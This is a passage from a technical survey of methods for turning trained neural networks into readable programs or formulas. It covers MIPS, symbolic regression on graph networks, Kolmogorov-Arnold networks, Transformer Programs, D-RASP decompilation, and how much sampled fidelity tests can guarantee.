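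Other programs are correct but needlessly complicated. For bitwise AND, which outputs 1 when both input bits are 1, the formula `x and y` would be enough, but the extracted program keeps two state bits and updates one of them with a six-clause formula.

### Which tasks MIPS solved

MIPS solved 32 of the benchmark's 62 tasks, meaning that it produced a program with 100% accuracy for each. The table groups the tasks by type and gives the number of state units in the smallest network found for each.

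| Type of task | Tasks | Solved | State units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy one item from the list | 7 | 7 | 1–6 |
| Add up all items, or the last few | 7 | 7 | 1–7 |
| Bitwise logic (AND, OR, NOT, XOR) | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Parity and similar | 7 | 5 | 1–3 |
| Differences, absolute values, equality | 5 | 4 | 1–2 |
| Simulated motion under a force | 4 | 3 | 2–4 |
| Add two numbers, in base 2 to 7 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
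| Running total modulo 3 to 8 | 6 | 1 | 1–67 |
| Binary division by 3, 5 or 7 | 3 | 0 | 2–4 |
| Minimum, maximum, majority | 5 | 0 | 1–21 |
| Others, such as palindromes and balanced parentheses | 8 | 0 | 1–81 |

Almost half of the solved tasks only require copying or adding. The networks had between 1 and 81 state units, and MIPS produced correct programs only from networks with seven or fewer. But 25 of the 30 failures involved networks with five or fewer, so size is not the main obstacle.

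Michaud and colleagues also dropped every task for which no network reached 100% accuracy. The 52% success rate therefore applies only to networks that had learned their task, and MIPS had selected each one for its small size. An existing network trained for another purpose might be much harder to convert.

For the solved tasks, the program and the network agree on all test examples, but only after rounding. The network for bitwise OR, for example, is linear and has a reported loss of about 0.03. It would have that loss if its outputs were 0.25 for two 0s, 0.75 for a single 1 and 1.25 for two 1s, which round to the correct answers.

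Noise in the state vectors is a common cause of failure. In one task, the network subtracts the absolute value of the previous number from that of the current number. The vectors nearly form a grid, but MIPS assigns the wrong integer to a few of them. A person can still recognise the formula in the resulting table. MIPS accepts a formula only if it fits every data point it checks, so a few wrong entries can make it reject the correct formula.

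In other cases there is no grid. The majority tasks ask which number has appeared most often so far, and the networks solved them with continuous values. For example, a network could store the share of 1s, which might go from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4. These values have no common spacing, so an integer can't stand for each one. Michaud and colleagues suggest adding decimal variables to the extracted programs.

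The choice of operations may explain some of the other failures. The integer search can test whether two numbers are equal, but it has no operation for finding the larger one or for dividing, so a maximum is hard to write in six symbols. *Weights to Code* (2026) avoids decoding by training a transformer whose internal computation is discrete from the start.

In January 2024, Michaud and colleagues also gave the tasks to GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's latest model, with sample inputs and outputs and three attempts at each task. It solved 30 tasks, including 11 that MIPS did not, and failed on 13 that MIPS solved. The comparison is now mostly of historical interest, and it did not test extraction because GPT-4 Turbo had no access to the networks.

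### Formulas for forces and dark matter

MIPS searches for formulas using symbolic regression, the task of finding a formula that fits a set of data. Many symbolic regression programs use a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters candidate formulas and favours those that are accurate and short. The search becomes exponentially harder as the number of input variables grows, so it usually fails on data with many interacting parts.

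In *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020) use a neural network to split the search for a formula into smaller searches. Suppose the answer is one formula applied inside another, and each has a billion candidates. Searching for both together means considering 10¹⁸ pairs. If a trained network has a separate part for each formula, we can fit them one at a time and consider only two billion candidates.

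They used graph networks, which suit systems of interacting objects. One part of the network, the message function, takes two particles and produces a list of numbers, the message from one to the other. The network adds up the messages each particle receives, and another part uses the total to predict the particle's acceleration. Newtonian mechanics has the same structure, since we add up the forces on a particle and divide by its mass to get its acceleration. *Learning Symbolic Physics with Graph Networks* (2019), an earlier version of this work, pointed out the correspondence.

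However, the messages do not have to resemble forces, because a network with 100 numbers per message can encode the same information in many ways. Cranmer and colleagues therefore constrained the messages during training in three ways. One version allowed only as many numbers as the simulation had dimensions, two or three. The other two kept all 100 but added a penalty to discourage the network from using more than it needed. One used an L1 penalty, which grows with the size of the numbers, and the other used a KL penalty, which grows as their distribution moves away from a fixed bell curve.

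They then tested how well a weighted sum of the true force components could predict the main numbers in the messages. An R² score of 1 is a perfect fit. Each cell gives the score in two dimensions, then in three.

| Simulated force | No constraint | 2 or 3 numbers | L1 penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to 1/r | 0.000; 0.000 | 1.000; 1.000 | 1.000; 1.000 | 0.796; 0.332 |
| Proportional to 1/r² | 0.004; 0.002 | 0.993; 0.994 | 0.990; 0.977 | 0.770; 0.214 |
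| Springs | 0.032; 0.036 | 1.000; 0.995 | 1.000; 1.000 | 0.883; 0.214 |
| Charged particles | 0.016; 0.013 | 0.947; 0.980 | 0.004; 0.002 | 0.185; 0.425 |

Without a constraint, the messages had almost no linear relation to the forces. Cranmer and colleagues say that the L1 penalty gave the highest correlations, but in their results the short messages did about as well as the L1 penalty on the first three forces and far better on charged particles.

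Finally, they ran the symbolic regression program Eureqa on the most important number in each message. For springs in two dimensions, it found this formula, where Δx and Δy are the distances between the particles in each direction and r is the total distance:

1.36Δy + 0.60Δx − (0.60Δx + 1.37Δy)/r − 0.0025

If we ignore the tiny constant and the difference between 1.36 and 1.37, the formula simplifies to (0.60Δx + 1.36Δy) × (1 − 1/r). It is zero when r is 1, the natural length of the simulated springs, and changes sign there, as a spring's force should. The weights 0.60 and 1.36 appear because the message mixes the horizontal and vertical components of the force, which a later part of the network can separate.

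Eureqa also recovered a 1/r² law and a force that switches off when two particles are less than two units apart. In another version, the network calculated energy instead of force, and the formula for two charged particles was 0.0019 times the product of their charges divided by r, which has the correct form. Cranmer and colleagues acknowledge that the method sometimes fails, especially when the messages are not compact.

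They then applied the method to a problem with no known formula. Dark matter gathers in clumps called halos, and the task was to predict how much denser than average the matter is around each of the 215,854 halos in a simulation. The network, trained with the L1 penalty, used only one number per message, and Eureqa found a formula that adds up the masses of nearby halos, giving closer ones more weight. Its average error was 0.088, compared with 0.121 for a simpler, hand-designed formula. A version that used the halos' speeds instead of their masses had an error of 0.120.

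In a further test, they removed the densest fifth of the halos before training. On the halos used for training, the network's average error was 0.063 and the formula's was 0.081. On the removed halos, the network's error rose to 0.142 and the formula's to 0.089.

The formula therefore predicts unfamiliar halos better than the network does, but it poorly describes how the network treats them. Given those error rates, their predictions must differ by at least 0.05 on average. Cranmer and colleagues also refitted the formula's constants to the original data, which makes the formula more accurate but not necessarily closer to the network.

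### Kolmogorov-Arnold networks

We can also build a whole network from parts that are easy to turn into formulas. Kolmogorov-Arnold networks (KANs), introduced in 2024, do this using functions of a single variable. Each connection in a KAN applies a learned curve to the value passing along it, where an ordinary network would multiply by a weight, and the units only add up the results. *Bayesian Kolmogorov Arnold Networks (Bayesian_KANs)* (2024) traces the design to a theorem that any continuous function of several variables can be built from continuous functions of one variable and addition.

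For example, a KAN can multiply two positive numbers x and y by passing each through a logarithm curve, adding the results and passing the sum through an exponential curve. To extract a formula, we plot each curve, recognise it as a logarithm or an exponential, and write down exp(log x + log y), which simplifies to xy.

The theorem gives only limited support for this, because the curves it guarantees exist can be too jagged for any short formula to describe. The objection is old, and *KAN 2.0* (2024) cites a paper titled *Representation properties of networks: Kolmogorov's theorem is irrelevant*.

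Recognising a curve is also unreliable when the data cover only a narrow range. Between −1 and 1, sin x and x − x³/6 are never more than 0.01 apart, so a small error in training could make either look like the better match, but at x = 3 the first is 0.14 and the second is −1.5. The same function can also be written in several ways. For example, xy equals (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4, so a different training run might produce a different formula. More recent work, including Bagrow and Bongard's *Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) and *In-Context Symbolic Regression for Robustness-Improved Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026), concentrates on this step from curves to formulas. A more basic limitation is that the method needs a KAN to begin with, so it can't be used directly on an ordinary trained network.

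### Language models that translate weights into code

By late 2026, language models could do some of this work without a fixed procedure. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra to translate into Python a network that plays Breakout. The researchers gave the models the network's weights and layout and the game's source code. They let the models analyse the weights with Python but told them not to run the network or simulate the game.

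Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested, and each took about four to six minutes to produce. In both models' analyses, two of the network's units track the ball's direction and four predict where it will land, and the next layer then moves the paddle there. Neither model found any connection to the bricks, so the network apparently ignores them. The models also translated three weaker Breakout networks and reproduced their mistakes in every state tested.

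This network has 20,486 weights, many more than any network that MIPS turned into a correct program. It was unusually easy to translate because Astra wrote the weights itself instead of training them, in effect designing a strategy and converting it into a network. Many of the units work as on-off switches, and only 815 of the weights are nonzero, whereas a Breakout network trained in the usual way uses nearly all of its weights. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) describes networks written by language models as "programs in network form". Perfect fidelity on such a network is therefore weak evidence that the same approach would work on a trained one.

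Goworek and colleagues also trained networks on three games that were not in the original experiments and asked Astra to describe the games from the networks' weights. Astra consistently worked out where things were on the board but mostly missed the rules. In Whac-A-Mole, it found the nine holes and named the game in all three attempts, but it described the player as collecting a mole by stepping on it, when the player has to stand still to hit it. It identified another game as Frogger three times, although the player was an asteroid dodging shots from a spaceship. The comparison with the Breakout translation isn't entirely fair, because Astra had no tools in this test and was asked to describe the game rather than write code.

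Other results also suggest that models fill gaps with familiar patterns. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights or is it just memorization on steroids?* (2026) found that a model did local arithmetic on the weights accurately but then used a familiar template to interpret the result. Network size also matters. According to *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026), Liu and Yang found that Astra could reliably read networks with 353 weights without tools but did worse with 3,457.

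High scores for reading a network's weights can be misleading as a measure of extraction. In Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi's *WeightBench* (2026), five language models scored between 0.47 and 0.93 out of 1 on ten reading tasks. The tasks involve identifying facts such as which environment a network was trained in, and a language model can often do this without identifying how the network computes its outputs. An extracted program has to give the right output for every input, which is a much stricter test.

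## Programs extracted from transformers

The Python programs that MIPS writes loop through the input and update a few variables, which suits a recurrent network. A transformer processes all positions together, so researchers usually describe it in a language designed for that, RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing). Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced RASP in *Thinking Like Transformers* (2021). A RASP variable has a value at every position in the sequence, and there are three main kinds of operation:

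- `select` compares a variable at each position (the query) with a variable at every position (the key). It returns a table showing which pairs of positions satisfy a condition.
- `aggregate` uses that table to average a variable, for each position, over the selected positions.
- An element-wise operation applies the same function at every position separately.

Together, `select` and `aggregate` correspond to one attention head, and element-wise operations correspond to the feedforward network. A layer usually has several attention heads running in parallel.

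Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, give a three-line program that reverses a string. In slightly simpler notation, it is:

```
length = aggregate(select(k=token, q=token, k == END), position)
target = length - position
output = aggregate(select(k=position, q=target, k == q), token)
```

The string has a marker at each end. The first line copies the position of the end marker to every position. The second calculates where each output symbol should come from, and the third fetches the symbol from there. For the string abc, the variables have these values:

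| | start marker | a | b | c | end marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| length | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| target | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| output | end marker | c | b | a | start marker |

The same three lines work for a string of any length.

Turning a RASP program into a transformer is fairly simple, but recovering a program from a transformer is hard. In an ordinary transformer, every attention head and feedforward network adds its output to the same vector, so the same numbers can encode several variables at once.

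### Transformers built for conversion

Friedman and colleagues change the transformer before training it so that its variables don't overlap. Their networks, called Transformer Programs, keep each variable in its own part of the vector. The first two variables are the symbol and its position, and every attention head and feedforward network adds another. Most variables can take only a fixed number of values, such as eight.

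Each head uses three existing variables: a query, a key and a value. It has a table that gives one matching key for each possible query. At every position, the head copies the value from the nearest position with the matching key, or from the start of the sequence if there is no match. Another kind of head counts the matches instead. A feedforward network reads only two variables, so a lookup table can describe it completely. If each variable has eight possible values, the table has 64 entries.

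All of these are choices between separate options, whereas ordinary training adjusts numbers gradually. During training, each option therefore has a probability, and the network uses random mixtures of the options. As a setting called the temperature falls from 3.0 to 0.01, the mixtures become closer to single options. After training, the researchers keep the most probable option for every choice. Software then turns each head into a Python function with a series of `if` statements and each feedforward network into a lookup table. By design, the Python program gives the same output as the finished network on every input, which is a fidelity of 100%.

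In one simple test, a transformer with two layers and one attention head per layer had to complete sequences such as a1b2b2a. The correct answer is 1, the number that followed a earlier in the sequence. The transformer got every test sequence right. Its first head copies the previous symbol to each position. Its second head finds a number whose previous symbol is the current letter and copies that number. Researchers call this arrangement an induction head and have also found it in ordinary language models.

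The researchers then tried seven harder tasks, using strings of at most 16 symbols for the tasks on parentheses and at most 8 for the rest. The accuracy below is the share of individual output symbols that were correct, and the line counts include a small library of basic functions.

| Task | Accuracy | Lines of Python |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse a string | 99.8% | 713 |
| Count how often each symbol occurs | 100% | 160 |
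| Count how many symbols occur equally often | 98.4% | 423 |
| Sort | 99.8% | 635 |
| List the symbols by frequency | 75.7% | 666 |
| Check parentheses of one type | 99.3% | 892 |
| Check parentheses of two types | 99.1% | 733 |

Programs this long are hard to understand, even though every line is ordinary Python. In one sorting program, for example, an attention head looks for a 1 for positions near the start and a 4 for later positions. If it finds the digit, the program becomes more likely to output that digit at those positions. This is a rule of thumb for short lists and would not sort longer ones.

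Standard transformers were more accurate on most of the tasks. When the researchers increased both the maximum length and the number of different symbols from 8 to 16, the gap exceeded 50 percentage points in the worst case.

Some of this loss arises because training can miss a correct program even when the restricted network can represent it. The three-line reversing program would fit in a two-layer Transformer Program, but training on strings of up to 16 symbols reached only about 24% accuracy in each of three runs. When Friedman and colleagues set the heads' choices and the feedforward network's input variables by hand and trained the rest, two of three runs reached 99.9%. When they left one of the heads' choices to training, nine of twelve runs stayed below 45%.

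Transformer Programs were also tested on ordinary text. When finding the names of people, places and organisations in news reports, the Transformer Program had an F1 score of 76.1, compared with 70.5 for a standard transformer. F1 combines the share of marked names that are correct with the share of real names found. On four text-classification tasks, the Transformer Program's accuracy ranged from three points below the standard transformer's to one point above it. But these four tasks may not require a complex program, since a simple method that ignores word order came within 1.2 points of the Transformer Program on three of them.

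*Adaptive Transformer Programs* (Lai-Dang, Kang and Son, 2025) presents an enhanced version of this framework to address its limited expressiveness and difficult training. According to *Weights to Code*, this version still keeps variables separate and trains the network to make discrete choices, and its variables are typically limited to categories or a finite range of values.

The Discrete Transformer, presented in *Weights to Code*, removes that limit by making every variable a single number that can be a decimal. Each attention head copies the number at one position, and each small feedforward network usually computes a new number from two existing ones. Training again lowers a temperature until the choices become definite.

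To extract the code, the method first checks whether each attention head always copies from a fixed distance back, or always copies the largest or smallest of the last few values. It uses symbolic regression to find a formula for each small feedforward network. It then works backwards from the output, dropping terms with very small weights and substituting the formulas into one another.

For the parity of the last two bits, x and y, the extracted code computes 3.57(x − 0.41)(y − 0.41) − 0.61, multiplies the result by −0.56 and adds 0.17x + 0.17y. After rounding, this simplifies to x + y − 2xy, which is 1 if exactly one of the bits is 1.

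The extracted programs scored 100% on 20 of the 24 tasks with whole-number answers, while MIPS solved 21 of the same 24, according to the paper. Accuracy was only 67% on division by 3 and 2% on simulated motion in a magnetic field. MIPS can't handle tasks with decimal values, such as a moving average, and the extracted programs had small errors on five of these. But the benchmark favours the method, because the researchers left out tasks whose rules their regression software can't easily express, such as recognising palindromes.

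The network's design also affects the extracted program. To find the larger of the last two numbers, the Discrete Transformer normally computes y + ReLU(x − y). Without feedforward networks, it instead learned an attention head that copies the larger number directly. Both programs are correct, so extracting one doesn't tell us which method an ordinary transformer would use.

### Decompilers trained on compiled networks

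Another approach treats extraction as a translation problem. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) trained a network to translate transformer weights into RASP programs. The training pairs came from Tracr, a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformers. The decompiler reproduced over 30% of the test programs exactly, and over 70% of its programs were functionally equivalent to the originals. A program can differ from the original and still be equivalent, for example if it carries out two independent steps in a different order.

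These results may not carry over to trained transformers. A compiler gives each variable its own place in the vector and translates each instruction consistently, so a decompiler can learn to recognise the resulting patterns. Ordinary training can mix several variables in the same numbers or spread one step over several attention heads. A training set of such networks would be hard to make because nobody knows the correct program for each one.

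### Rewriting an ordinary transformer exactly

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, work with transformers trained in the standard way. These have the same design as GPT-2 but are much smaller, with one to four layers. The method first rewrites the entire network as a program, which is usually far too long to read, and then removes as much of the program as possible.

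The program is in a dialect called D-RASP, short for "Decompiled RASP". Its `select` operation returns a score for each pair of positions instead of a yes or no. As in a transformer, `aggregate` uses softmax to turn these scores into positive weights that add up to 1, then takes a weighted average. Another operation, `project`, turns a variable into a score for each possible output symbol.

The rewriting works by separating sums. Each vector entering the first layer is the sum of one part for the symbol and one for its position. An attention score multiplies the vectors at two positions together using learned matrices, so it splits into four terms, just as (a + b)(c + d) splits into ac + ad + bc + bd. One term depends on the two symbols, one depends on the two positions, and each of the other two depends on one symbol and the other symbol's position.

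Each term corresponds to a table that a person can inspect. With an alphabet of 26 letters, the table for pairs of symbols has 26 × 26 = 676 entries, whether the network's vectors have 16 numbers or 256. The head's output also splits into a weighted average of the symbols and a weighted average of the positions. A transformer with one layer and one head becomes a 13-line program.

Layer normalisation makes this separation more difficult. Before each step, it divides the vector by a measure of how spread out its numbers are. This divisor depends on the whole vector, so the contributions of its parts can no longer be separated. Huang and colleagues replace the division with multiplication by a constant. They prove that if this replacement does not change the network's outputs, the D-RASP program gives exactly the same outputs as the network.

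To support this assumption, they cite earlier work in which language models lost little performance after further training to work with a constant. This is weak support for making the assumption about a network without such training, so the researchers also have to test it on each network.

The exact program also grows very quickly. Each head makes a new version of every existing variable, so four heads turn the two starting variables into ten. The method tries to split the feedforward network into one part per variable, which doubles the number to 20. Every later layer multiplies the number of variables by ten again, and each head needs a separate `select` for every pair of variables. For four heads per layer, the researchers' formula gives these sizes:

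| Layers | Variables | Lines in the program |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 56 |
| 2 | 200 | 2,016 |
| 3 | 2,000 | 165,616 |
| 4 | 20,000 | 16,201,616 |

### Cutting the program down

The method never writes out all 16 million lines. It prunes the network in large pieces first and only then breaks down whatever remains:

1. Prune the connections between heads, feedforward networks and the output. Each connection has an adjustable gate, and closing the gate replaces the information with a constant. Training closes as many gates as possible while keeping the outputs close to those of the original network. It also finds the constants for layer normalisation.
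2. Split the remaining connections into separate paths, one for each variable, and prune these. If possible, split each feedforward network into parts that read one variable each.
3. Split the remaining attention scores into terms for pairs of variables, and prune these too.
4. Replace the remaining tables and functions with simple operations from a library, such as "choose the previous position" or "keep only the largest entry". If no library operation matches a table closely enough, simplify it by pushing its entries towards zero and rounding them to whole numbers.

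Huang and colleagues measure fidelity as the share of inputs on which the program and the network make the same prediction at every position that counts towards the network's training. They repeat the pruning with different penalties for size, and count a network as decompiled if at least one program reaches 90% fidelity. They then choose the shortest such program.

The final simplifications are allowed to reduce fidelity a little further, but average fidelity was 93% after the first pruning and 95% at the end. Library operations replaced 34% of the `select` operations in the published programs, 30% of the `project` operations and 19% of the feedforward operations. People still have to interpret the rest by looking at tables of numbers or sample inputs and outputs.

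### What the programs do

The simplest example comes from a network trained to find the most frequent character in a string. In simplified notation, its program is:

```
share = aggregate(select(all positions), token)
score = project(share, in == out)
prediction = softmax(score)
```

The first line gives every position the same weight, so the average is each symbol's share of the string. For abbc, ignoring the markers, the shares are 0.25 for a, 0.5 for b and 0.25 for c. The second line uses each symbol's share as the score for predicting that symbol. The third line turns the scores into probabilities, and b has the highest.

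Huang and colleagues extracted a three-line program from each of two networks. The full translation of the one-layer network has 56 lines, and that of the four-layer network has 16,201,616. They also trained ten copies of the one-layer network from different random starting weights. All ten gave the same program, even though pruning left seven different patterns of connections. This is possible because the program describes what the network computes but not which head computes it.

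Copying a list of symbols that are all different takes a few more lines:

```
s1 = select(k=position, q=position, k == q - 1)
previous = aggregate(s1, token)
s2 = select(k=previous, q=token, k == q)
following = aggregate(s2, token)
score = project(following, in == out)
bias = project(END)
prediction = softmax(score + bias)
```

The first two lines store the previous symbol at every position. The next two find a position whose previous symbol matches the current symbol, and fetch the symbol there. This is the induction head again. The `bias` line gives the end marker a constant score, which is the highest score when there is nothing left to copy.

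Suppose the list is 7 3 9, followed by a separator. The network then produces the copy one symbol at a time:

| Current symbol | What the program finds | Output |
|---|---|---|
| separator | the symbol after the start marker | 7 |
| 7 | the symbol after 7 | 3 |
| 3 | the symbol after 3 | 9 |
| 9 | nothing left in the list | end marker |

The first row works because of a special rule that matches the separator with the start marker. The program also shows why the symbols must all be different. If the list contained 7 twice, two symbols would follow a 7, and the program could not determine which to copy.

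Some of the other programs are readable even without a suitable library operation. In the sorting program, a table gives the highest scores to numbers slightly larger than the current one. Given the list 10 15 4 9, the program gives the largest weight to 9 after it outputs 4. A feedforward operation then keeps only the largest entry, so the program outputs 9.

Another program recognises balanced strings of a (open) and b (close) nested up to four deep. It has to compare the counts of a and b, but averaging gives only each symbol's share of the sequence. The start marker occurs exactly once, so its share is that of a single symbol. The program allows another a whenever a's share minus b's share is less than four times the marker's share. After five a's and two b's, the shares are 5/8 and 2/8, and the marker's share is 1/8. The difference is three times the marker's share, so the program allows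 another a.

### Which networks gave a program

Huang and colleagues wanted to test the conjecture that if a short RASP program solves a task, a transformer trained on short inputs will also get longer ones right (length generalisation). One possible explanation is that the transformer learns such a program, which works at every length. Earlier studies had compared tasks that have short programs with tasks on which transformers generalise, but hadn't shown that the trained networks contain those programs.

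The researchers trained networks on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of up to 150. They searched over network sizes and training settings and kept the network that generalised best for each task, plus some others for comparison. A network counted as length-generalising if it was at least 90% accurate on inputs of 101 to 150 symbols.

Eight of the 11 algorithmic tasks had at least one network that generalised, and the method decompiled at least one such network for each. These tasks included finding the most frequent character, sorting, counting from one number to another and several kinds of copying. No network generalised on parity, binary addition or copying strings with repeated symbols, and the method failed on all three.

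The results were less consistent for 17 formal languages, where the network predicts which symbols can come next in a valid string. In the table, "nested" means balanced strings of a and b up to the given depth.

| Result | Number | Languages |
|---|---|---|
| Generalised, decompiled | 9 | Tomita 1, 2 and 7; nested to depth 2, 4 and 12; an even number of a's; runs of a, b, c, d and e in that order; any a's and b's, then d, then any b's and c's |
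| Generalised, not decompiled | 5 | Tomita 4; nested to depth 3; a number of a's divisible by 4; repetitions of abab; any 0s, 1s and 2s, then a 0, then only 2s |
| Did not generalise, not decompiled | 3 | Tomita 3, 5 and 6 |

The networks for these languages trained only on valid strings, so the programs do not tell us how the networks treat invalid ones.

### What a failure means

The successful extractions are good evidence that some ordinarily trained transformers learn short programs, because each program has to agree with its network on 90% of inputs up to three times as long as those used in training. Huang and colleagues argue that networks that do not generalise to longer inputs probably rely on heuristics that cannot be written as a short program, so failing to decompile them is "an interesting scientific insight" and not a fault of the method.

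The five languages in the middle row of the table are the main problem for this argument. Their networks were 100% accurate at all tested lengths, and at least two have short programs. For nesting to depth 3, we only need to change the 4 in the depth-4 program to a 3. For Tomita 4, which forbids 000, a program can copy the previous symbol as in the copying example and allow another 0 unless the current and previous symbols are both 0.

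Extraction failed on all of these networks because no version with constants in place of layer normalisation reached 90% fidelity. It failed for the same reason on every network in the main experiments that did not length-generalise. These networks may have learned something more complicated, or layer normalisation could be part of a simple calculation that D-RASP cannot separate into readable variables. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that assuming constants can replace layer normalisation could hide a short program, but say that this seems uncommon. However, their method failed on five of the 14 languages whose networks generalised.

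They also pruned the failed networks with layer normalisation left in place. Most still needed a large share of their connections to reach 90% fidelity. This is better evidence that the networks have no simple program, but it is still limited because a network can spread one simple step over many heads. It then needs many connections even though a short program could describe the result.

The 90% threshold also affects which networks count as failures. Huang and colleagues say they chose it by common sense. Because a single disagreement makes the whole input count as a mismatch, the threshold is hard to meet on long inputs. If a program agreed with its network at 99.8% of positions, and the disagreements were independent, it would match the network on only 82% of inputs with 100 scored positions. The network for depth 12 fell slightly below 90% in the first stage, but further pruning raised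 its fidelity above the threshold, so the researchers counted it as a success.

Decompilation can also fail because the program must match the network even on lengths where the network makes mistakes. A network might follow a simple program on inputs of up to 50 symbols and behave unpredictably on longer ones. Huang and colleagues tested this on six networks that were nearly perfect on the training lengths but generalised badly. When they required a match only on inputs of up to 50 symbols, they could decompile three of the six. Those three networks did have simple programs for the inputs they had learned to handle, despite the original failure. The other three still had almost no fidelity once constants replaced layer normalisation.

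Repeating the training also weakened the link between length generalisation and decompilation. For each of the eight algorithmic tasks, the researchers trained ten networks that differed only in their random seed. These are the tasks where the numbers differ:

| Task | Networks that length-generalised | Networks decompiled |
|---|---|---|
| Three interleaved majority votes | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Copying a list in reverse | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
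| Copying strings in which no pair of neighbouring symbols repeats | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

At least three networks therefore gave a program without length-generalising, and at least three others generalised without giving one. The link is still a strong tendency, since the numbers were the same for the other five tasks. But the perfect separation on the algorithmic tasks in the main experiments partly reflects which networks the researchers trained and kept.

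Earlier theoretical work shows that C-RASP, a dialect based on counting, can't express the last language in the table's middle row, where only 2s can follow the final 0. Huang and colleagues prove that C-RASP is equivalent to a restricted form of D-RASP that rounds its numbers and ignores positions. The theory therefore predicts the method's failure on this language, but the network's perfect accuracy is unexpected. Huang and colleagues suggest that their test strings may have been too easy, because they left out the kinds of difficult strings that earlier researchers had used to expose transformers' errors on this language.

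## What agreement between a network and its description proves

A claim that an extracted description matches its network can mean three different things:

- **Sampled agreement:** they gave the same output on the inputs that someone tried.
- **Complete agreement:** they give the same output on every possible input.
- **Shared method:** the network reaches its outputs by the steps in the description.

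Most published fidelity figures measure sampled agreement, which is the easiest of these to check.

### What a sample can guarantee

If a description disagrees with its network on more than 1% of inputs, the chance that the two agree on a random input is less than 99%. The chance that they agree on 300 independent random inputs is less than 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, so a test of that size would usually find a disagreement.

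More generally, if the true rate of disagreement is above ε, the chance that m random inputs all agree is below (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). To keep this chance below δ, we need

m ≥ ln(1/δ) / ε

With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, ln(1/0.05) is about 3.00, which gives 300 inputs, whatever the size of the network. Showing 90% fidelity, the threshold Huang and colleagues used for transformers, takes 30 agreeing inputs, and showing 99.9999% takes about three million.

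A description with fidelity below 99% would pass the test less than 5% of the time. This doesn't mean that a description that passes is 95% likely to have fidelity above 99%, because that probability also depends on how often the extraction method produces bad descriptions. The test inputs must also be new, because agreement on inputs the method used to build the description proves very little.

Angluin had already proposed replacing equivalence queries with random tests of this kind, according to *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020). *Regular Inference on Artificial Neural Networks* (Mayr and Yovine, 2018) applied the idea to neural networks, and *Regular Inference over Recurrent Neural Networks* (Mayr, 2019) gives a fuller account.

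L* can make many proposals, and each test is another chance for a bad one to pass by luck, so the sample has to grow with each round. In round i, Mayr uses (i ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / ε strings, which limits the chance of wrongly accepting a bad proposal in that round to δ/2ⁱ. These chances add up to at most δ over any number of rounds. With ε and δ both at 0.05, the first round needs 74 strings and the tenth needs 199.

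Since L* may never finish, Mayr also limits the number of states and the length of the queries. A DFA returned at one of these limits has failed its last test, but the test result still bounds how often it disagrees with the network. If the two disagree on 3 of 199 strings, Mayr's formula gives an upper bound of 8.7% on the true rate of disagreement, with 95% confidence. The formula is conservative, and a standard exact calculation gives an upper bound of about 4%.

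In one experiment, an LSTM misclassified 43% of test strings for its target language. Twenty extractions from this network gave six different DFAs with 11 to 13 states, each disagreeing with the network on fewer than 5% of test strings. The DFAs therefore described the network well even though the network was a poor model of the language. But two DFAs that each differ from the network on 5% of strings can differ from each other on as many as 10%, so the guarantee doesn't determine a single automaton.

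### What the sample misses

The guarantee covers only the distribution that the sample came from. Suppose a description is wrong on every input of a rare kind that makes up 0.5% of the distribution. It still has a 22% chance of passing a test with 300 inputs. If the rare kind makes up 0.01%, the chance is 97%. In both cases a pass is correct, since the description's fidelity is above 99%.

The input distribution may also change. If the rare inputs that the description gets wrong become 30% of what the network receives in use, the description will be wrong 30% of the time, even though the guarantee still holds for the original distribution. One common change is that the network receives strings longer than any in the sample. Testing on ordinary strings can also miss a fault that a targeted search finds within seconds, as happened with the email network that accepted "25.net".

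One of Mayr's examples is a network that classifies sequences of actions on a shopping website as valid or invalid. Its error rate on test sequences was one in 16,000. Yet it accepted an invalid sequence in which a customer adds a product to the cart, empties the cart and then makes a purchase. Most of the extracted automata, including the one Mayr shows, reject this sequence.

Mayr uses the disagreement to point out that the network has missed an important rule. But someone who had only the automaton would conclude that the network enforces the rule. The statistical guarantee allows this because its tolerance is 5%.

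### Why complete agreement is hard to check

Two DFAs are easy to compare. We run them side by side and list the pairs of states they reach together. A machine with four states and one with five can reach at most 20 pairs. If the two states in every reached pair either both accept or both reject, the machines accept exactly the same strings.

Networks have no such short list. Even a feedforward network with 300 yes-or-no inputs has 2³⁰⁰ possible input combinations, and there is probably no shortcut that always works. This is because a network can represent any logical formula made of clauses such as "x or y or not z". A single unit can compute this clause by firing when x + y − z is greater than −1. If the output unit fires when, and only when, every clause is true, then some input makes the network output "yes" exactly when the formula can be satisfied. Deciding whether such a formula can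 be satisfied is NP-hard.

If a network encodes a logical formula, an empty rule set, which always answers "no", matches the network only if the formula can't be satisfied. Checking even the simplest possible description can therefore be intractable. Finding the smallest exact rule set is hard for the same reason, since that set is empty only when the formula can't be satisfied. *On the complexity of rule extraction from neural networks and network-querying* (Golea, 1996) studied this kind of problem and is the usual reference for the worst-case result. A particular trained network may be much easier to check than one built to encode a hard formula.

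Wurm's *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* studies how hard it is to decide whether rules hold for a network, whether they contradict each other, and whether they determine the output for every input. Rules that hold for the network and determine the output for every input describe it exactly, so complete agreement can be checked by testing these two properties.

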